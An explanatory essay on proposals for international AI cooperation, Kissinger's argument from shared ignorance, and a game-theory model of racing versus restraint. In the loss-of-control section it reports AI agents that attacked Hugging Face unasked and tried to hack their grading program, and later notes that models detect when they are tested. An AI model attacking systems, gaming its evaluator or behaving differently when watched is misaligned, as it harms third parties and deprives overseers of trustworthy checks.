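# Calls for international cooperation on AI, and Kissinger's argument from shared ignorance

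## Who calls for cooperation on AI and what they ask for

Calls for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) are proposals that governments, including rival governments, act together to reduce the technology's dangers. They come from the heads and employees of AI companies, scientists, and serving and former officials. Some proponents ask governments only for regular meetings, while others want a worldwide ban on certain systems. Most proposals are aimed chiefly at the United States and China. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, called for cooperation in his last years, arguing that neither country understood what it was building. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a call of their own.

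Nearly all the recent calls concern *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of developing them. Developers train these systems with very large amounts of *compute*, the computing power used to build or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Because compute can be counted, it is a convenient way to define where the frontier begins. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, proposed in June 2026 that binding rules should apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic wants to switch later to thresholds based on what a model can do, because dangerous models will probably require less compute over time.

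The other terms come from Cold War diplomacy. *Arms control* means agreed limits between states, including enemies, on making, testing, holding or using weapons. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A *confidence-building measure*, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, lowers the chance that one side misreads the other without limiting what either can build. *Track II dialogue* is talk between scientists, former officials and other private citizens of rival states, who have no authority to bind their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together, are one example.

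### Three dangers and the partners each requires

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser under President Biden, thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control has some merit but breaks down in several places. For example, Sullivan (2026) argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that arms-control talks dealt chiefly with states threatening other states, whereas AI also brings threats from non-state groups and from the systems themselves. A government has to deal with different people depending on which of these dangers it wants to reduce, so they are worth keeping apart, though speeches on the subject tend to treat them as one.

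Loss of control is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that they cannot stop it. An incident in July 2026 made this less hypothetical. A swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they also tried to hack the program grading their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, might seize control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he does not present this as a measured forecast. He is also alarmed by *recursive self-improvement*, in which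 AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, because capabilities could outrun anyone's understanding of them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress and a good outcome, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

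The partners against this danger are the few companies that train frontier models and the governments with power over them. These partners have to include rivals, since a system that has escaped its developer would not necessarily stay inside the developer's country.

An agreement on misuse by non-state groups would need to include many more countries, because such a group could get hold of a capable model even in a country that builds none. Sullivan says terrorists could use cyberattacks that paralyse infrastructure, new bioweapons that evade detection or treatment, disinformation campaigns and armed drones against both the United States and China. The hard case is the *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. People who agree about the danger of misuse can still disagree about whether an agreement should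 restrict such models. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had turned to a Chinese model while fighting off OpenAI's agents, because it carried fewer restrictions than comparable US tools. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he concluded that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself.

The oldest worry is war between states. As armed forces hand more work to AI, commanders have less time to decide, and an automated system could start or escalate a conflict that no government wanted. The partners who matter most here are military powers, above all those with nuclear weapons, including Russia, though it has only a minor role in frontier AI. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, Russia had opposed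 similar language in multilateral bodies. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, are best suited to this danger because it arises from misreading and haste. They do much less against terrorists, whom governments can't reach that way.

### Why the calls centre on the United States and China

The United States and China are among the partners for all three dangers. They have the leading AI companies and large nuclear-armed forces, and people all over the world use their models. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* describes them as the two dominant players in AI development, and Sullivan calls them the only AI superpowers. An agreement that left out either country would fail to cover much of frontier AI development.

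President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Those calling for cooperation disagree about whether such a lead helps or hinders an agreement. Amodei thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later, so he supports continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to offer a mutual deal and use the threat of trade pressure to get it. Amodei's timing is also awkward, because if the danger may arrive in six to twelve months, three to five years is a long time to gather leverage.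 His plan partly addresses this problem by starting with American and allied companies and with narrow agreements, but these steps leave Chinese developers largely free in the meantime.

In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute objects to Amodei's preference for starting with democracies. It argues that a bioweapon designed with the help of a frontier model would threaten people whatever their governments' political alignment, and that a failure to control AI would harm coalition members too. The objection is persuasive about who must eventually join the agreement, but less so about where to begin, since a small group can test and repair a common rule before asking a mistrustful rival to accept it.

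### From talks to an international agency

Calls for cooperation on AI differ in how much they would require of a state. The least demanding would have governments only talk to each other. In increasing order of demand, others would have them warn each other of incidents, share testing methods, accept limits on their own AI development, give up certain systems altogether, or submit to an international agency. This order is rough, because an agency that only published standards would constrain a state less than a strict limit on development would. Several proponents want more than one of these measures.

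**Talk.** Sullivan asks for sustained, senior-level diplomacy between Washington and Beijing. He values Track II meetings but sees no substitute for direct contact between governments, even if it starts modestly. In his experience, even modest steps have been slow. The one sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and a 2024 meeting of diplomats and experts in Geneva, the first of its kind, produced no significant results beyond a list of risks that needed more work. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, offers a more detailed plan in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier would lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. The agenda would be limited to risks that neither country can handle alone, such as accidental nuclear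 escalation, engineered organisms and financial instability. Bishop drafted the plan with the help of an AI model and doubts that the politics will allow it. At the private level, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced a meeting of leading AI scientists from the two countries in *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*.

**Warnings of incidents.** On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*. An incident channel between governments is a confidence-building measure because it doesn't limit what a state may build. People who don't want cooperation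 to go further can therefore accept it. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, yet Arab News reported that his government was discussing a notification system with China for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

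**Shared tests and safeguards.** At the Security Council, Amodei also asked for "common global standards for testing AI models", covering both loss of control and misuse, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, suggested that the two governments agree on which safety concerns are urgent and share AI research. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, a light framework in which a wider group of states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. He argues that self-preservation can lead rivals to cooperate where friendship cannot, and he cites cooperation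 on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. Of these, only proliferation resembles AI. No great power thought that ozone-depleting chemicals would decide who dominated the century, whereas Trump, whom Greminger quotes, said that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period".

**Limits on development.** *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known call of that year, asks for ways to limit AI development but leaves open when to use them. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody can currently slow everyone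 down together. Leaving the timing open helped to gather signatures from people who disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for making it common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and hoped that companies would start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. OpenAI's reply, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

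By September Amodei had gone further, arguing in an essay that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check the companies' promises, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. The Indian Express reports that he would begin this global step with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and compulsory tests before release, and might go on to a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He considers a full worldwide pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check.

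Altman and Amodei have an obvious interest in the outcome, and critics can point to their conduct. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after the two men first called for pacing. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race was "the product of choices" by the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) in order to set an example of safety along the way. These points suggest that governments should not leave the design of the limits to the companies, though they do not refute the argument that no company or country can slow the field alone.

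In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a more detached view. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the United States to develop verification technology and prepare the diplomacy now, because otherwise pacing will not be an option if it turns out to be necessary. This also seems to me the most defensible reading of the employees' request.

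**Bans.** On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, things AI should never be permitted to do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a narrower ban, a binding treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The broadest proposed ban comes from a 2025 open letter against building superintelligence. In a poll released with the letter, about two in three US adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until someone had shown it to be safe and controllable. The policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that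 the letter didn't explain how a moratorium would work, while the blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Altman has said that the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally (quoted in The Millennium Project, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Altman's requests to the Security Council in September were much more modest. In a September 2025 speech, Guterres also cited older agreements, on nuclear arms control and aviation safety, as proof that states can agree on rules for destabilising technologies (UN News, 2025). Sullivan explains why the nuclear model is hard to copy. The IAEA polices a fairly straightforward line between peaceful power and weapons,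 and missiles and warheads have signatures that a rival can detect and count. The same AI model, however, may both speed up medical research and help someone kill, and inspectors cannot yet determine everything a model can do.

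## Kissinger's argument from shared ignorance

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023), who negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union and the American opening to China, spent much of his last seven years on AI. His case for cooperation, in short, is that every country should join in controlling AI because no country understands it. This version is a reconstruction, since Kissinger doesn't seem to have put it that way himself. He said at various times that the makers of AI cannot explain its results or foresee its consequences, and that Washington and Beijing should talk about limits, but he rarely joined these remarks into a single argument.

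### From a worry about knowledge to arms control

Kissinger came to the subject of AI by accident. At the 2016 Bilderberg conference, a private forum for American and European leaders, he was trying to avoid a lecture on AI when Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, met him at the door and urged him to go back in. Kissinger told the story in 2021 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. After the conference, Schmidt organised seminars of four or five people for him every few weeks.

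Kissinger's first essay on AI was about knowledge more than diplomacy. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he wrote that algorithms interpret data mathematically but "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". The Enlightenment had taught Europeans to trust conclusions they could reach by reasoning, and he feared that people would come to rely on conclusions nobody could reach that way. He asked AI developers to think through the philosophical questions and the US government to take the dangers seriously. The philosopher Yuk Hui, replying in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), read the essay as a search for a new philosophy.

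In 2019, in remarks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Kissinger suggested that arms control for AI might be impossible. *The Age of AI* (2021), written with Schmidt and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, was more hopeful about talks between rivals, but Kissinger was still vague about what they should agree on. The South China Morning Post quoted him that year as wanting both sides to limit conflict over AI "by some kind of understanding", while the United States kept up its own performance. At the Council on Foreign Relations he complained that Americans had no equivalent of the university seminars that worked out the ideas behind nuclear arms control, and that talks with China had not even begun. When the moderator asked whether Chinese leaders were open to such talks, he said he didn't know.

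Kissinger's warnings became more urgent in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology famous. In a February newspaper article, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warned that even the creators of these systems did not know everything the systems could do. Speaking by video to the Bund Summit, a finance forum in Shanghai, he asked the United States and China to regulate AI without "an attempt for one side to achieve domination", according to the South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger warns US-China decoupling would harm AI governance*. In October, weeks before he died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out their programme in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared in 2024.

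It is not clear how he overcame his doubts of 2019. Kissinger and Allison still concede that AI is far harder to observe than a warhead, so he had not solved that problem. He does seem to have come to see the danger as greater. In The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), the interviewers asked whether talks were feasible when Washington thought China wanted to supplant America and Beijing thought America wanted to keep China down. He answered, "I think it's necessary." He added that the approach might fail, and that the United States had to be strong enough militarily to survive the failure.

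### The argument in four steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI gives results whose causes people cannot explain. Kissinger spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations of extraordinary results "for which one does not know how they come about".
2. No government can therefore foresee what its own systems, or a rival's, will do. *The Age of AI* has a version of this claim, which Gizmodo quotes: powers that create or use an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is or exactly what it will do".
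3. No government can therefore plan to prevail, or to stay safe, by its own efforts alone. In earlier arms races "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail", Kissinger told the broadcaster CBS in May 2023, whereas AI was "a totally new problem intellectually". Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, reported the interview.
4. All governments therefore have a reason to study the dangers together and to limit some uses. In the Economist interview he asked for "baby steps towards arms control" and remarked that the arrival of machines which understand more than their makers ever conceived "affects the Chinese as much as us".

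The first two steps are close to Kissinger's own words, and the fourth is his policy, but he mostly left out the "therefore". In October 2023 he and Allison came close to reversing it in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which treats ignorance as a handicap and fear of catastrophe as the reason to act. The paper opens with questions that nobody could answer with confidence, such as whether AI would let small groups make deadly viruses or would erode nuclear deterrence. It then argues that leaders should act despite this uncertainty, because they already knew enough about the danger to begin making hard choices, which they would have to revise as they learned more.

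Kissinger and Allison's original argument also gives less support to the idea that all countries should join. They wanted to begin with the United States and China, because they thought only those two had the talent, institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They expected to need a global order in the longer run because every country would want to use AI while keeping its own society safe. They did not base this on shared ignorance. Other advocates have appealed to ignorance more directly. The Office of Senator Sanders justified his meeting of American and Chinese scientists by saying that the people building AI admit they may not be able to control it.

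### What he asked governments to do

Kissinger wanted talks between the United States and China to start with their presidents. In the version he gave The Economist, the American president would skip the list of grievances and tell his Chinese counterpart that the two of them were the greatest dangers to peace. Each would appoint a small group of advisers with rapid access to the other group, and the presidents would meet once or twice a year to review the work. The agenda would include Taiwan and technology. On technology, each government would show the other "controllable material about new capabilities", which presumably means information that would inform the other side without arming it. He suggested William Burns, then director of the CIA, for the American group, along with an academic and a technologist such as Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

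In October, Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately about AI around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it stopped its companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, joined by others who had thought about AI's consequences, would prepare the next round of talks on the model of Track II dialogue. Formal negotiations would follow, at first only among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would aim at an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA. They also wanted a national commission in the United States to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.

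They rejected some stronger proposals: Elon Musk's six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's global governing body. They argued that all of these would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Yet they also called for an international agency, which is a little awkward. The difference is probably that their agency would come out of negotiations between states that keep developing AI, and would not have authority over those states. But they never specified what it would inspect, so it is hard to tell how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

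The most concrete limit Kissinger and Schmidt described was on automatic weapons. In TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, an interview about *The Age of AI*, Kissinger said that an attack may come faster than a human brain can analyse it, which gives a commander reason to automate the response, but that an automated response may rest on a judgment the commander would never have made. Schmidt wanted the major powers to agree on mutual limits to how fast such systems run. Neither man thought governments should get rid of the technology, and Kissinger said it was too late to do so because too much of life already depended on it.

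### How much is really unknown

Kissinger conflated not knowing why a system gave a certain result with not knowing what it will do next. His favourite examples illustrate only the first. One was halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with the help of a neural network. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the scientists knew the drug worked but not why. He overstated their ignorance, because the biologists did find out how halicin kills bacteria (it disrupts the electrochemical gradient across their membranes). It was unclear how the network had recognised the molecule as promising.

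His other example was a chess program, evidently DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself for a few hours and came up with strategies that human players had never recorded. The example is awkward for his argument because a grandmaster may be unable to foresee or explain the program's individual moves but can still predict with great confidence that it will win. A system that nobody can explain may therefore still be predictable in the way that matters to its owner.

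The argument needs another premise to get from unexplained results to unforeseeable ones, and Kissinger supplied it in the TIME interview. A commander might order an AI weapon to destroy a certain target, and the weapon might classify something else as a better match for the description. Kissinger said nobody had tested such weapons in broad operations, so nobody could tell what would happen when AI fighter planes from both sides met. He also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a system that interprets its goal slightly differently from its owners may be far from their purpose after five years. Good results in past trials are a much poorer guide in war than in chess, because war lacks the fixed rules and agreed way to win that chess has.

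The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio, concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It also found that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. The unrequested attack on Hugging Face is consistent with these findings. The findings concern the world's most advanced developers, so a government that relies on them can hardly claim to foresee more than they do.

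Still, the ignorance is far from total. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the algorithms, data and computing power AI depends on have all improved at a fairly regular, exponential rate, which makes rough forecasts of progress possible. Schmidt told TIME that technologists can usually make good predictions about technology five years ahead, and often ten. In the same interview he admitted he had never imagined that governments would use the internet to interfere in elections, or that it would power the anti-vaccine movement. His record suggests that technical capabilities are easier to predict than how people will use them, which is what governments mostly need to know.

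Even forecasts of capability have changed a lot, including within Kissinger's own circle. Schmidt guessed in 2021 that computers would begin to set their own objectives in about fifteen years. Two years later, Kissinger and Allison reported that some experts expected this within five. These were different people's guesses, but a government that switched from the first to the second would have had to bring its plans forward by about eight years. Specialists also disagree about what the technology would mean for war. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) differ on whether AI that matches human abilities would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. They also differ on whether the greater risk lies in the ambiguous period before such AI arrives or in the race to build it.

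### Who knows more than whom

Kissinger's remark that AI affects the Chinese as much as the Americans is true of the difficulty of explaining AI's answers. Developers in both countries train large neural networks by similar methods, and neither group can fully explain why a network gives a particular answer.

Knowledge of what a particular model can do is much less evenly spread. Its developer has run tests on it that a rival government has not seen, and can repeat them at any time. Kissinger recognised this imbalance. He told The Economist that building a leading model cost a billion dollars, that there could perhaps be only ten in the world, and that a country might then deal with another "by monopolising that knowledge". He thought that relying entirely on such power would probably destroy the world, since nobody would fully know the consequences. But a country can only be tempted to monopolise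 knowledge if it has knowledge that others lack.

Within each country, too, the companies that build frontier models know more about them than the officials who would have to negotiate over them. Kissinger had seen something similar in Moscow. When he began to describe weapon capabilities in a negotiation with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet minister responsible for production made such a scene that colleagues took him out of the room. The Americans later wondered whether the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had known what his own country's weapons could do. An AI negotiation might well begin in the same way, with diplomats learning about their own country's systems from the other side. Kissinger valued arms control partly because the two sides "could educate each other", though an official who wants to keep secrets would see this as a drawback.

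So "shared ignorance" describes the long-term effects of AI better than it describes the present balance between the two governments. Neither knows what those effects will be, but each knows some things about its own systems that it would rather keep from the other.

### Ignorance as a reason to race

Even if both sides were equally ignorant, each could still try to win. Schmidt accepted nearly everything Kissinger said about how little anyone understood. Yet at the Council on Foreign Relations he argued that if AI became as capable as a human thinker, the United States should make sure it got there first, so that no other country could use such a system against it. He also approved of restrictions on exports of chip-making equipment to China. By his reasoning, a state should try to be first to develop a technology that might prove decisive, even if it doesn't know whether it will.

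Kissinger never told Washington to give up its lead either, but he objected that Americans had not worked out what it was for. He told the same audience that a technological edge was not decisive "if you can't explain to yourself what its use is". He also appears to have grown more doubtful that either side could win. In 2021 he allowed that both sides might have "the theoretical capability of winning" a conflict over AI but should choose not to use it. His remarks to CBS suggest that by 2023 he doubted anyone could even say how winning would work.

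Part of Kissinger's later pessimism came from what modern weapons are known to do and had little to do with ignorance. In a 2023 talk to The Economic Club of New York, he argued that with modern technology distance no longer protects a country and every target is vulnerable. If he is right, both sides have grounds for restraint even if they understand their AI perfectly.

Uncertainty can also make a rival look more dangerous. The Lawfare article argues that the mere prospect of a rival using AI in unexpected ways is enough to worsen a military strategist's existing security fears. In *Genesis*, Kissinger and his co-authors imagine a state that acquires superintelligence and wants to make sure that nobody else does. It would reasonably suspect its rival, which faces the same uncertainties and stakes, of considering a similar move. Their shared ignorance therefore pushes both sides towards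 striking first.

A more modest version of the third step survives these objections. A state that doesn't understand AI can try to get ahead, and may succeed, but it cannot be confident that being ahead will make it safe. The claim is clearest for loss of control, because the country that wins the race would be the first to have a system it may be unable to stop. It is less clear for military advantage, where a lead in technology that nobody fully understands could still be worth having.

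### The veil of uncertainty

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that ignorance can help people agree on rules that will bind them for a long time. Someone voting on tomorrow's tax knows whether he will pay it, but someone choosing a constitution can't tell which side of each later dispute he will be on, so he has a selfish reason to prefer rules he could live with in any position. Brennan and Buchanan called this a *veil of uncertainty*. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls asked people to imagine not knowing their place in society, while people choosing a constitution really don't know how things will turn out for them.

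The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to agreements between states in 1989. Governments bargaining over a new international arrangement often cannot tell how it will affect their interests over the years. Young thought this uncertainty makes them more willing to accept terms that seem fair to all parties, and that negotiators do better to settle the rules before the winners and losers become obvious. Kissinger and Allison reach a similar conclusion about timing on AI, but for a different reason. They want restraints in place before states build AI into their security structures.

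However, the theory requires people to be unsure about their own position. Card players can agree on fair rules before the deal even if they understand the game perfectly. They would find it much harder after seeing their hands, however little they understood the game. Kissinger's texts are mainly about not understanding AI, and the governments think they know their own positions, as Trump's boast of a large lead suggests. Kissinger himself observed that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology.

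Shared ignorance supports some rules better than others. It supports a duty to warn the other government when an AI system escapes its developer's control, because neither side can tell whose system will escape first, and so whether it will give the warning or need it. The same holds for sharing methods of containing such a system. Shared ignorance does less to support a cap on the computing power used to train a model, because both governments can estimate today which of them the cap would bind first. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is closer to the duty to warn, since both countries would suffer from a machine's mistake and neither can know which side's machine will make it. Shared ignorance thus makes a fairly good case for the early and modest parts of Kissinger's programme, but a much weaker one for limits on how far each side may develop its AI.

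Secrecy is a problem even for the modest parts of cooperation. Kissinger once called the other side's ignorance a weapon, and if it is one, a government gives it up by explaining what it has learned. He returned to the point at the Council on Foreign Relations, arguing that a state that warns its adversary about a danger may teach him something "that he may not have developed yet", and so make him better able to do harm. For example, if American researchers discovered that a certain training method produces agents that can break into almost any network, a useful warning to China would have to describe the method, at least roughly. That description might be all a Chinese laboratory needed to build such agents itself.

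Kissinger offered only a partial answer. The phrase "controllable material" suggests that governments could disclose some things and withhold others. They could report an accident, or how they had contained it, without explaining how to build the system. Kissinger expected critics to complain that the Chinese would take more information than they gave. He didn't deny that his course was dangerous, but he thought the critics had no alternative.

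A further difficulty is that shared ignorance can prolong a conflict, as Kissinger's favourite historical warning suggests. He often compared the present with the First World War, whose leaders expected it to be over in six months. By 1916, he told The Economist, people in Britain, Germany and France were discussing a peace without victory. But the Germans had prepared an offensive at Verdun and the British one on the Somme, and both thought they might win. Both attacked, and by his count close to two million more people died. The governments were about equally ignorant of the future, and their ignorance allowed each to keep hoping. Kissinger believed they would have found a way to end the war if they had understood what was coming. Similarly, the nuclear restraint he admired came after leaders had grasped what a nuclear war would do to their own countries.

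The argument therefore works best when governments are only partly ignorant about AI. They need to know enough to fear a catastrophe rather than dismiss it as speculation, but too little to be confident that it will fall on somebody else. If they knew more, the stronger side might be able to calculate that it would come out ahead. This reading is closer to what Kissinger and Allison wrote than to the slogan that nobody understands AI. It also makes joint scientific work more important to the plan than it first appears, because without that work the two governments may never fear the same things.

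### Fu Ying's reading from Beijing

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, discussed AI with Kissinger and Schmidt at a forum in Beijing in November 2019. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, a sympathetic essay on their book, she accepts the book's central concern that AI can reach correct conclusions without showing its reasoning. She also agrees that military AI could make it harder for rivals to read each other's intentions. She takes up the book's practical suggestion that, although absolute trust between China and the United States may be out of reach, talks at several levels could give them a common strategic vocabulary and a better idea of each other's red lines.

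She complains that the book draws its ideas and history largely from the West, and so says little about how AI will affect developing countries. She also complains that it raises more questions than it answers and offers few concrete solutions. The second complaint was fair in 2021, though Kissinger's proposals of October 2023 partly address it. The first applies to those proposals too, since they leave most countries waiting until the two leading powers and a few others have settled the framework.

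Fu sees American policy as the main obstacle. She writes that the US government discourages technological cooperation with China, imposes restrictions designed to slow China's development, and has shown little willingness to discuss international governance. She concludes that Kissinger's appeals do not reflect the government's actual position. She is much gentler on China, listing its principles, regulations and initiatives as evidence of responsibility and hardly mentioning its secrecy or military programmes, so her account is best read as the view of a well-connected former official. Even so, she identifies a problem that the argument from ignorance leaves out, which is that a Chinese official may agree that nobody understands AI and still regard American talk of shared danger as a way to keep China behind.

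Kissinger told The Economist that Chinese leaders resented the American assumption that China would earn privileges by behaving well within a system whose rules America had made. He said they wanted to take part in making any new rules. AI is unusual in having few international rules so far, so Washington could invite Beijing to help write them without first giving up rules of its own.

Scholars have already tried this on a small scale. Since October 2019, Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, have run a joint project on AI-enabled weapons. It works on shared norms, such as building the laws of war into these weapons and forbidding their use against civilian nuclear power plants and large dams. Fu admits the work has been difficult, but the talks have continued while relations between the two governments worsened. The participants can discuss a ban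 on attacking dams without telling each other how their countries' AI works, which may be one reason for their progress.

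## When rival states gain from restraint

A government that fears AI may still race to build it, because the cost of holding back depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the two situations that writers on AI most often have in mind. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back, but only if it expects the other to do so too. (The hunters in the story can catch a stag together, but each will go after a hare if he doubts his partner.)

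The difference matters to diplomats because it affects what an agreement needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would gain by breaking the agreement, so it needs penalties. In an assurance game, nobody gains by breaking an agreement that the other side keeps, so the parties mainly need good evidence that the other side is keeping it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts (another name for assurance games), and two states might well be in both situations at once.

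### A worked example

Suppose that two states each decide once whether to race towards more powerful AI or to restrain their development. If nothing goes wrong, joint restraint is worth 60 to each. A state that races alone gets 90 and leaves the other with 20. If both race, each gets 50. A catastrophe costs each of them 200, whoever caused it, and can happen only if somebody races. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see what changes when the risk does. Subtracting 200 times the probability of catastrophe gives each state's expected payoff:

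| Risk of catastrophe | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| 5% if one races, 10% if both do | 60 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | 60 | 50 | −20 | −10 |
| 20% if one races, 40% if both do | 60 | 50 | −20 | −30 |

With risks of 5% and 10%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings it 80 instead of 60 if the other restrains, and 30 instead of 10 if the other races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and get 30 each, half of what joint restraint would have given them.

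With risks of 20% and 30%, a state whose rival restrains does better by restraining too (60) than by racing (50). If the rival races, the state does better by racing (−10) than by restraining (−20). This is an assurance game, in which joint restraint and joint racing are both stable. With risks of 20% and 40%, restraint is better even if the rival races, because racing too would lower the state's payoff from −20 to −30. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs an agreement to hold back.

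Racing alone is worth 90 − 200*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe if one state races, so it beats joint restraint only while *p* is below 15%. If the rival is already racing, a state with these payoffs should join in as long as doing so adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. These limits depend on the size of the prize. If the lone racer's prize were 120 instead of 90, racing alone would beat joint restraint up to a risk of 30%, so a leader who believes that the winner takes everything may race even if he fully accepts the danger.

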